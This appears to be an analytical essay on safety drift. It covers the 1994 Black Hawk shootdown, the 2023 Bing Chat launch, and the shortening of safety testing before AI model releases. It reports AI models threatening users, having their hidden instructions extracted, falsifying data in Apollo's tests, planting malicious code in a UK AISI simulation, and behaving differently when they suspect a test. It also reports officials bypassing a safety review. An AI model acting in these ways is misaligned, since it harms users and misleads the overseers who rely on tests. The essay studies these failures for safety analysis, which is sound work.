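In the designed state, planners write rules for an organization in which every unit depends closely on the others. They tend to plan for the worst case, partly because nobody wants to be blamed for an accident that a missing rule might have prevented. In Iraq, the planners assumed that fighters, helicopters and controllers would have to coordinate every flight, and wrote rules for searches, codes, frequencies and reports.

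The engineered state begins when people put the plan into operation. They follow the rules but find that they usually need the other units less than the planners expected. In Iraq, the Army and Air Force worked from different bases and kept apart in the air, with fighters normally above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. Handing over a helicopter that would soon turn back took the controllers time and brought no benefit they could see.

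People resolve this mismatch by doing what the task seems to need, which brings the organization into the applied state, where practical drift happens. New staff learn the job from colleagues instead of the manual, and each uneventful day makes the written rule harder to defend. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains that this state can last for years because the adapted practice suits daily conditions and nobody feels pressure to change it. Operation Provide Comfort flew for about three years without an accident.

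The system fails when a rare event suddenly makes the units depend on one another while they are still following their local practices. On April 14, the F-15 pilots met helicopters they did not know were there. The lives of the people in the helicopters then depended on the schedule, the identification codes, the controllers and the pilots' reports all at once.

After a failure, managers usually tighten the rules, which starts the cycle again. Snook warned that tighter rules leave more room for later drift, because they fit ordinary work even less well. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders had changed the rules of engagement and added helicopter flight times to the daily order. Hundreds of other corrections followed, and not all of them were stricter rules. The Army's helicopters got radios that worked with the fighters', which made the procedure for talking to them easier to follow.

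### Why drift is harmless until units need one another

While units work separately, each can change its methods without affecting the others. A helicopter crew using the wrong code does no harm if nobody needs the code to decide whether to shoot, so the crew gets no sign that the practice is dangerous.

Each unit also knows about its own shortcuts but assumes that the others still follow the rules. Snook considered this assumption essential to the failure. The operation's commander made a similar mistake. He had flown as a passenger on the Black Hawks and thought the AWACS was tracking them well. He had also seen the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

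Assuming that everyone follows the rules is dangerous because it changes what people conclude from missing information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 helicopters in the zone are friendly and 100 are hostile, and that no hostile helicopter can identify itself as friendly. If friendly crews and schedulers follow the rules so well that only 1 in 100 friendly helicopters goes unidentified, there will be 9 unidentified friendly helicopters and 100 hostile ones, so the probability that an unidentified helicopter is hostile is about 92 percent. If local practices leave every friendly helicopter unidentified, the probability falls to 10 percent, but a pilot who thinks everyone follows the rules will still believe it is 92 percent.

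The F-15 pilots had some reason for doubt. *Engineering a Safer World* quotes the officer who ran the weekly squadron meetings as saying he had repeatedly warned pilots that any helicopter they detected was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations.

### How well practical drift explains the shootdown

Practical drift explains why the pilots lacked information better than it explains why they fired so quickly. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the fighters. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots in the operation had discipline problems. About a week before the shootdown, some had at first ignored an airborne commander's order to break off an engagement. The director of operations then told the F-15 representative that the airborne commander's word was final. Failing to report an unidentified aircraft so soon after that reminder does not look like slow, unnoticed drift.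 Officials also described an intense rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due to enter the zone minutes later and might have had the chance to shoot instead. Snook gave more weight to fighter pilots' trained reflexes and how rarely they saw combat in peacetime.

Some of the departures from procedure may not have mattered. An Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a reply to some of their electronic queries whichever code the helicopters used, and nobody has established why they did not. The radio frequency may not have mattered either, because the two types of aircraft could not talk to each other unless the F-15 pilots switched their radios to the plain mode.

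Other gaps were there from the start. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had established a procedure for handing over helicopters, so the controllers had adapted the one for airplanes. Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers from sitting together. Leveson and colleagues dispute this because controllers normally didn't hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side.

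Researchers also disagree about what was unusual that day. Leveson and colleagues thought the local practices seemed safe until the helicopters flew deeper into the zone than normal. But *Engineering a Safer World* reports that Black Hawks had often flown that far in the previous three years. If so, the rare event was probably a deep flight that came both before the fighters' search and on a new AWACS crew's first day.

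Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They did not get compatible radios until after the accident.

The broken rules that investigators find after an accident may not have caused it. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Dekker's objection that as many deviations may precede safe outcomes as accidents. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes further and argues that such variation is usually a "drift to success," as people learn to handle uncertainty. The Flight Safety Foundation uses "practical drift" for movement either toward an accident or away from one. Testing Snook's version would require comparing units that drifted and had accidents with units that drifted safely. But Bisbey found a lack of direct empirical research on practical drift,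 and what was known came from studying past accidents.

### Comparing the three theories

The theories of Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook call for different evidence.

| | Migration model (Rasmussen) | Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Practical drift (Snook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | The way of working, toward the boundary of safe performance | The standard for what counts as acceptable | Each unit's practice, away from written procedure |
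| What drives it | Pressure to save money and effort | Harmless outcomes, interpreted under production pressure | Rules that do not suit daily work while units are loosely coupled |
| Who could see it | Someone who tracks the safety margin across the whole system | Someone who compares today's standard with the original | Someone who compares practice with procedure in several units |
| Evidence for it | A series of changes that each saved money or effort and reduced the margin | Records in which the same problem goes from unacceptable to acceptable after nothing bad happened | A rule still in force, a different local practice, and other units that relied on the rule |
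| Evidence against it | The margin held despite strong pressure, or shrank without it | Decision-makers still thought the problem dangerous and went ahead anyway | The units knew about one another's practices, or the rule never existed |

More than one theory can apply to the same event. Keeping helicopters with the en route controller saved effort, as Rasmussen would expect, and three years without an accident made the arrangement look safe, as Vaughan would expect. Snook's theory adds that people in one unit were relying on rules that another unit had stopped following. Written records usually show what the rule was better than they show what one unit believed about another, so investigators often have to establish those beliefs through interviews. By then, people may have strong reasons to change their accounts. The F-15 pilots, for example, were facing possible charges of negligent homicide.

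## Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. Within ten days, users had published conversations in which the chatbot's replies were insulting or threatening, and Microsoft had limited how long a conversation could last. Reporters then found that a user in India had complained about the same behavior almost eleven weeks before the launch.

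Like *Challenger*, Bing Chat was launched under pressure after an early warning. But it is harder to establish who knew what in Microsoft's case. NASA's signed reviews recorded what its engineers and managers believed about the O-rings, whereas the public evidence on Bing Chat is mostly company statements, press reports and testimony.

### The tests in India and the forum complaint

Microsoft's codename for the chatbot was Sydney. After the launch, company spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was a feature "based on earlier models that we began testing in India in late 2020," and that the lessons from those tests "have helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview" (quoted in Mollman, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, 2023). The Verge reported that the first public tests inside Bing took place in a small number of countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft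 has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023).

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot was misbehaving. Gupta wrote that it became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its reply included "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes a further reply from the thread, which ended "I am beyond your feedback."

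Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out, so some of its hostility may have been provoked. In an exchange with another user, dated December 5 and described by Futurism, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk now owned it. Neither Mollman nor Futurism could authenticate the transcripts, but they closely resemble the conversations that people published in February.

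Another person in the thread wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) recounts that the support agent who answered did not seem to know that the chatbot existed and asked whether the post was about "a Bing issue".

### The launch and the first cap

*Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge* (Microsoft, 2023) presented the new Bing as a preview, and most people had to join a waitlist to use it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model. Bing trailed far behind Google, and Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that the chatbot could give Microsoft a head start in selling a technology ChatGPT had just made famous.

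The timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) shows that problems quickly followed the launch. By February 10, users had found a way to make the chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. On February 15, Willison published examples of hostile replies, including "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." The next day, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He had preferred the new Bing to Google only a week earlier.

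On February 17 Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Such a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so an argument with the user becomes part of the input for the next reply until the session ends. Microsoft expected the cap to bother few people, because the vast majority found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

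Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* reports that Microsoft had not seen the problem with long chats in its internal tests. Both statements may be true, but the Indian tests took place outside the lab, with ordinary users, at least one of whom had reported the problem on Microsoft's website.

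### Raising the cap

Microsoft began to relax the limits within days. By June both were six times as high as in February.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The first increase followed complaints about the cap. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, Microsoft said that 6 turns would suit most people's daily use and that it was working on how to bring back longer chats responsibly. Microsoft introduced the daily limit of 100 turns on February 24 as part of a larger update (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). It did not announce the increase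 to 8 turns in a blog post, and Neowin learned of it from users and a manager's tweet (*Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023).

On March 8, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that engineers' steady progress on quality was "giving us confidence to expand the testing" (Digital Trends, 2023). The limits rose often enough that Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* joked that increases might become a weekly story. Microsoft tested the limit of 20 before confirming it, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). On May 4, Microsoft removed the waitlist and opened the preview to everyone, as it announced in *Announcing the next wave of AI innovation with Microsoft Bing and Edge* (2023). Four weeks later it raised the limit to 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn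 limit to 30*.

The table resembles the lubrication schedule at Alaska Airlines, where each longer interval became the starting point for the next. Every increase in the session cap was between 20 and 50 percent, so no single step looked dramatic. The benefits were also easy to see, as Bing had reached 100 million daily users, partly because of the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

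But Microsoft could learn from each step much more easily than the airline could. Users see a chatbot's hostile reply at once, whereas a worn screw gives no sign of trouble in normal flight. Microsoft also had usage data from many conversations and could lower the cap within a day. It was changing the product as it raised the limits, and a post copied in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced tests of a setting for choosing precise, balanced or more creative answers. Small steps with quick feedback are a reasonable way to find a safe limit, and Cook and Rasmussen thought such steps safer than large jumps.

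By June, however, the cap was 30 turns and protected very few conversations. If Microsoft counted questions and replies as separate messages, a 30-turn conversation had 60 messages, more than about 99 percent of conversations had before the first cap. Almost all the protection therefore had to come from improvements to the model and its instructions.

The increases therefore look more like learning than erosion, although the evidence for learning comes mainly from Microsoft's own description. The best test would compare the rate of hostile replies at each conversation length before and after each increase. A falling rate would justify a longer limit. If Microsoft had relied only on the absence of new embarrassing headlines, it would have repeated the shuttle managers' mistake. Mehdi reported progress in his tweet but did not give these rates, so outsiders had to guess. gHacks' *Microsoft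 pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the higher limit as a sign that Microsoft's tagging system was working.

### What emerged about the decision to launch

The Wall Street Journal reported later in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI also suggested that Microsoft move more slowly, according to a Journal passage quoted by HKCERT. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Neowin notes, and people at OpenAI had an interest in placing the blame elsewhere.

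Microsoft (2023) said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* that it and OpenAI had set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that met them needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models the board had reviewed.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, gave Roose (2024) a different account. He had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

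Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he reversed this and said Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version of the model" that became GPT-4. A flight is a limited trial on some of a product's users. Shaw confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said it approved them later.

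Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI. He had told them that the joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

Evidence that Microsoft hurried to beat Google is more circumstantial. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* suggested that the success of ChatGPT and Google's work on its own chatbot, Bard, might have pushed Microsoft to go ahead. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push* also suggested that Microsoft rushed, in its case to increase use of a search engine that earns money from advertising. These are commentators' inferences.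 They are consistent with Bing's market position and OpenAI's reported warning, but no manager has described choosing the launch date for this reason.

### Which standard existed, and who departed from it

Microsoft departed from the clearest standard, the requirement for a joint safety review, when Bing tested the early GPT-4 model in India. Shaw's statement that approval came later suggests that the trial needed approval, though the people running Bing may have thought that a small trial did not count as a release.

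The rule may also have been less settled in 2022 than Microsoft's later description implies. Shaw told Roose that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the early 2023 release, while Microsoft's document dates the joint board's processes to 2021. If Microsoft was still setting up the procedure, skipping a step would not necessarily be a sign of drift.

Snook's theory of practical drift fits part of this episode. The rule remained in force while one unit did not follow it, and OpenAI's directors had reason to think the board was checking new uses of GPT-4. But practical drift is gradual, and a single unreviewed test does not show a trend. The case for drift would be much stronger with evidence that the companies had reviewed similar tests at first and later stopped.

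The GPT-4 enhancements that Toner asked about may also have lacked approval. Another possible example came out in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about the release of GPT-4 Turbo, according to Piedmont Exedra.

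If these accounts are right, the safety review was easy to avoid more than once. But a false statement about whether a review is necessary would be deception, which doesn't fit the theory of drift well because the theory is about people who think each step they take is reasonable. Skipping a review is also different from giving testers less time, which some AI companies did later.

The Deployment Safety Board's later approval gives some support to Vaughan's theory. Reviewers who approve a test after it has ended may treat the lack of serious harm as a reason to accept both the model and the missing review. Whether the board reasoned this way is unknown, and it may instead have examined the results properly and found them acceptable.

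Microsoft had general standards for its AI products as well. In 2022 it published a 27-page document on applying its responsible AI principles. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the chatbot's possible harms before the launch. Nobody has published a specific limit on hostile replies that the chatbot exceeded. Without such a limit, it is hard to say that these replies went from unacceptable to acceptable, as burned O-rings had at NASA.

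### Whether the complaint reached anyone who could act

The forum complaint apparently did not reach the managers responsible for Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." Matsakis reports that Parakhin later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. The failure to pass on the complaint would be a clear example of structural secrecy, because a support agent who does not recognize a product can hardly forward a complaint about it to the right engineers.

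Kokotajlo's account partly conflicts with this. If the safety board learned of the tests through reports of strange behavior, some people with authority to object knew something was wrong, even if nobody had shown them Gupta's post. However, Kokotajlo's information was secondhand. Shaw's correction, as Roose reported it, covered the model and the missing review but not what the board had heard about Bing's behavior.

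The absence of complaints would have been weak evidence in any case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 conversation in 1,000 turned hostile and that 1 in 100 affected users wrote about it on the forum. A test with 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 hostile ones but produce only about one post. A reviewer who read 3,000 random conversations would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hostile exchange.

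This makes it quite plausible that a few complaints did not stand out, but it is a weaker excuse for the failure to look. Microsoft already knew that chatbots could go badly wrong in public. In 2016 it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of launch, after Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter. Scott said Tay had convinced the company that it had to solve such problems.

### Older models or an accepted risk

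Roulston's phrase "earlier models" suggests another reason the Indian tests did not stop the launch. If the early chatbot ran on older technology, Microsoft might reasonably have considered its faults out of date. This explanation probably holds for the tests in 2020 and 2021, but Shaw's correction weakens it for 2022, when at least some users received answers from an early version of GPT-4. Nobody has established which model produced the replies that Gupta posted.

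The change of model also undermines Parakhin's reassurance. A quiet year with mostly older models gave little evidence that the model Microsoft was about to launch would be safe, just as 24 shuttle flights in warmer weather gave little evidence that a launch at 31°F would be safe.

Managers may instead have known that the chatbot might misbehave and decided to release it anyway. That would be a deliberate choice rather than drift, closer to the behavior of the "amoral calculator" whom Vaughan contrasted with NASA's managers, although the calculation need not have been callous. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," Mehdi said that February, in an interview quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a company had to test its product with people. The Decoder found the launch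 hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own principles but saw some merit in the argument that society has to take part in developing such models.

The case for a public test was stronger for Bing Chat than for a shuttle. Most of the harm was reversible, the preview had a waitlist, and Microsoft introduced the cap ten days after the launch. In Rasmussen's terms, the hostile conversations were closer to a near miss than to an accident beyond the boundary of safe performance. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot on the public in India and apparently did not read the results carefully enough, which weakens the case. Releasing a product to learn from its users is a safety method only if the company has a working way to collect what they report.

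If OpenAI's reported warning reached the people who chose the launch date, a deliberate gamble explains the launch better than drift does. They probably accepted a general risk of strange answers without knowing about the specific complaint from India. Drift better explains the preceding months, when a test went ahead without its review and a user's warning got no further than the support desk. Even in those months, part of the hazard came from the model itself, which OpenAI reportedly thought needed more training. Better training might have prevented most of the hostile replies, even if nobody at Microsoft read the forum.

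## Time for safety testing before model releases

Microsoft ran tests in India before the joint safety board had reviewed them. A company can also keep its safety review but shorten it. This saves time immediately, and on release day a model that passed a one-week test looks the same as one that passed a six-month test.

### What the reported figures count

When OpenAI (2023) announced GPT-4, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. In another launch passage, which Willison quotes, it described this work as "iteratively aligning" GPT-4 using lessons from adversarial testing and ChatGPT. The six months therefore included training as well as testing. Some of that training made the model more useful, so OpenAI would have needed part of this time even if it had cared only about the product.

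GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet the leadership's launch date, although employees complained. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough but that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

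OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested various versions of the model from early March to late June.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the shortened testing was for o3 and that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

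METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, publicly made a similar complaint. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release that August.

In 2026 the US government added its own delay to a model release. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported on June 26 that officials wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI first gave the model only to trusted partners so that the government could assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test OpenAI's next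 major model, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Time | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 6 months | OpenAI's own safety and alignment work, including training | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1 week | Internal tests under the Preparedness Framework | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal; a member of OpenAI's team confirmed it |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Almost 4 months | Outside red teaming of several versions, partly after the launch | OpenAI |
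| o3 (April 2025) | Days | Time for some staff and outside testers | Financial Times, in The Decoder |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4 weeks | METR's access before release | METR |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 13 days | From the report of the government's request to the public release | Stan; Hiscott and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3 days | Apollo's tests of a near-final version | OpenAI |

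These figures do not form a trend, because the table mixes time for training, internal tests and outsiders' access. Alaska Airlines' lubrication intervals, by contrast, can all be compared in flight hours once the last one is converted from months. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports a reduction of more than 95 percent between GPT-4 and o3, but it compares OpenAI's whole six months of work on GPT-4 with the few days that some testers had with o3. METR's access times are easier to compare because the tester is the same, and they did not shrink steadily.

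The best evidence that testing time was really cut comes from the Financial Times' sources, who compared their own deadlines with earlier ones. They were anonymous and may have been unusually dissatisfied, but METR's public remark about o3 supports their account. All the figures are for OpenAI, so they do not show whether Google or Anthropic test for longer.

### What testers cannot do in a week

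According to Jikguard, a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers who had only a week would have missed them.

Testers also need time to find out how capable a model can be. An AI agent consists of a model and the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. If the software is poor, the agent fails at tasks the model could do. In 2024, METR had about ten days to test early versions of OpenAI's o1. Small improvements to the software raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do, which is the main thing a company needs to know when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

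Fine-tuned tests take even longer because they require special datasets and outside experts. Testers train a copy of the model further, for example on specialist biology, to see what a determined misuser might get out of it. This shows what the model could do if somebody removed its refusals, whereas an ordinary test may show only that it refuses to help. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuned tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, The Decoder reports. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gave no such result for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized this omission, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

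A company can start testing early by using checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. This is a fair answer when a checkpoint falls far short of a dangerous capability, because the last stage of training is unlikely to close a large gap, but it is weaker when the checkpoint falls just short. Differences between checkpoints and final models matter more now because OpenAI's models have come closer to the company's limits over time, and Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

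People also need time to act on what they find. Before the GPT-4o tests, the preparedness team agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it made a bad result easier to report. But the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to study them.

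OpenAI released Astra before the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) knew how much the model's malicious actions in a test were affected by its suspicion that the environment was simulated. The institute had given Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as planting harmful code in outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the result would be much less worrying if it attacked only targets it correctly took to be fake. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the system card.

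OpenAI could argue that delaying Astra would have kept users on a worse-behaved model, since Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model already in use, on most of the company's own tests. OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever Astra uses tools for outside users. But Astra was better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, so its failures could do more damage even if they were rarer.

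### Safety documents published after release

A system card or model card is a company's description of a model's tests and risks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. Outsiders could not examine the full assessment behind GPT-4o's score until almost three months after the release.

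Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the first model card about three weeks later. The experimental label makes little difference to the risk if the public can use the model. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to EA Crux Project. For o3-pro, which gives o3 more computing time per answer, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. That is reasonable only if the o3 tests allowed for the ability gained from more computing time, and METR's experience with o1 suggests that this gain is hard to estimate.

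A company may finish its tests before releasing a model and then spend weeks writing them up, so late publication does not prove that the testing was late. With GPT-4o, however, outside red teaming continued for more than a month after the launch. OpenAI held back some of the model's multimedia features during this time, which limited the harm that problems found late could cause.

OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of the release. Six days later it expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. On September 22 it corrected health scores that had come from a wrongly configured test. The correction shows that at least one faulty evaluation got through the checks before publication, though neither change shows that the release was unsafe.

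### How far automation can replace time

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, responded to the Financial Times report by saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. Some testing also happens during training, so the last few days before a release are only part of the total testing time. The GPT-4o team, for instance, had already tested an earlier version and held practice runs with evaluators in several cities.

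The Astra card shows some of what automation can do. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had Astra redo the last step of each, and used another model to look for misaligned behavior. That model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At ten minutes per task, one person would need about four and a half working years to check the whole set once.

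In its three days, Apollo ran Astra through one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's rate is about 0.10 to 0.27 percent. Yet Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because its time was limited and, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples. Another 10,000 runs would narrow the range but would not show how often Astra falsifies data when it thinks nobody is testing it. Apollo would need more realistic tests to measure that, and people need time to design them.

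Some safety tests also take a minimum amount of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full test program takes 60 days: 40 for running and scoring tests, and 20 for expert trials that must be done one after another. If automation makes the first part ten times faster, the program still takes 24 days, and even instant automated tests would leave the 20 days of trials. A company that allows one week for testing must have started the trials on an earlier checkpoint, found a way to shorten them, or dropped some of them.

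Problems that develop slowly are hard to find in a short test. OpenAI's simulation replayed one step at a time, so it could not show what an agent does over several weeks or how a large group of agents affects its members. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that such problems become more common as models improve, and that testing periods may therefore have to get longer.

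### Telling efficiency from a shrinking margin

OpenAI could test the efficiency claim by hiding known faults in a model, such as a dangerous skill or a habit of lying about failed work, and asking separate teams to find them under the old and new schedules. If the one-week team found as many faults as the team with several months, the shorter schedule would have reduced safety little. Any shortfall would directly show how much of the safety margin had been lost.

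The dates on which testers find problems also help show whether a test lasted long enough. If testers find 20 new problems on the first day and none on the sixth or seventh, another week of the same tests will probably add little. If they are still finding several a day when the test ends, the company stopped too early. These dates cover only the kinds of problem the tests can detect, so the company would also need to count serious faults users found after release and ask whether a longer test would have caught them.

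Release decisions are also evidence of how a company uses its safety tests. A company that sometimes postpones a launch because of a test result is using its tests to control risk. If it never postpones a launch for this reason, its models may be safe, or the company may keep to its launch dates whatever the tests find.

OpenAI has not published enough evidence to settle whether shorter testing reflects greater efficiency or a smaller safety margin. The clearest sign of a smaller margin is that OpenAI reportedly left out tests on fine-tuned versions of its newer models, rather than running them faster. The Astra simulation is a good example of real efficiency, since people could not have done it by hand in any reasonable time.

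The history from GPT-4o to GPT-5 looks partly like Rasmussen's counter-gradient, in which a safety effort works only while people keep it up. The preparedness team's representative recalled that after GPT-4o, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" A year later, testers were complaining that they had only days, and a few months after that METR had four weeks to test GPT-5. Vaughan's theory, in which deviations come to seem normal, fits less well because the people who ran the GPT-4o tests still thought the schedule was bad.

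### Release pace in autumn 2026

The interval between releases is a rough measure of current production pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on September 3. At that pace, a company that tested each model for six months would have three newer models waiting by the time it finished with the first. OpenAI added safety information to the Astra card about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and about its always-on agents, called dots, a week later.

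Rivals were releasing models just as quickly. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 by late July and Muse Spark 1.3 by early September. Astra started out behind both Muse Spark 1.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on one widely used index of model ability, according to Willison (2026). A company whose newest model is already behind its rivals' has a strong reason to release the next one soon.

AI is also speeding up the development of new models. In September, OpenAI said that its agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). Automation that speeds up testing may therefore leave testers no better off, because it also gives them more models to test.

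Frequent releases are less concerning when each is a small update to a well-tested model, which needs less new testing than a large advance. Cook and Rasmussen thought small steps were safer. But by OpenAI's own rating, Astra was a large step in cybersecurity, and it came after the same eight weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thought good examples could counteract it. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. Eadicicco (2026) reported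 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

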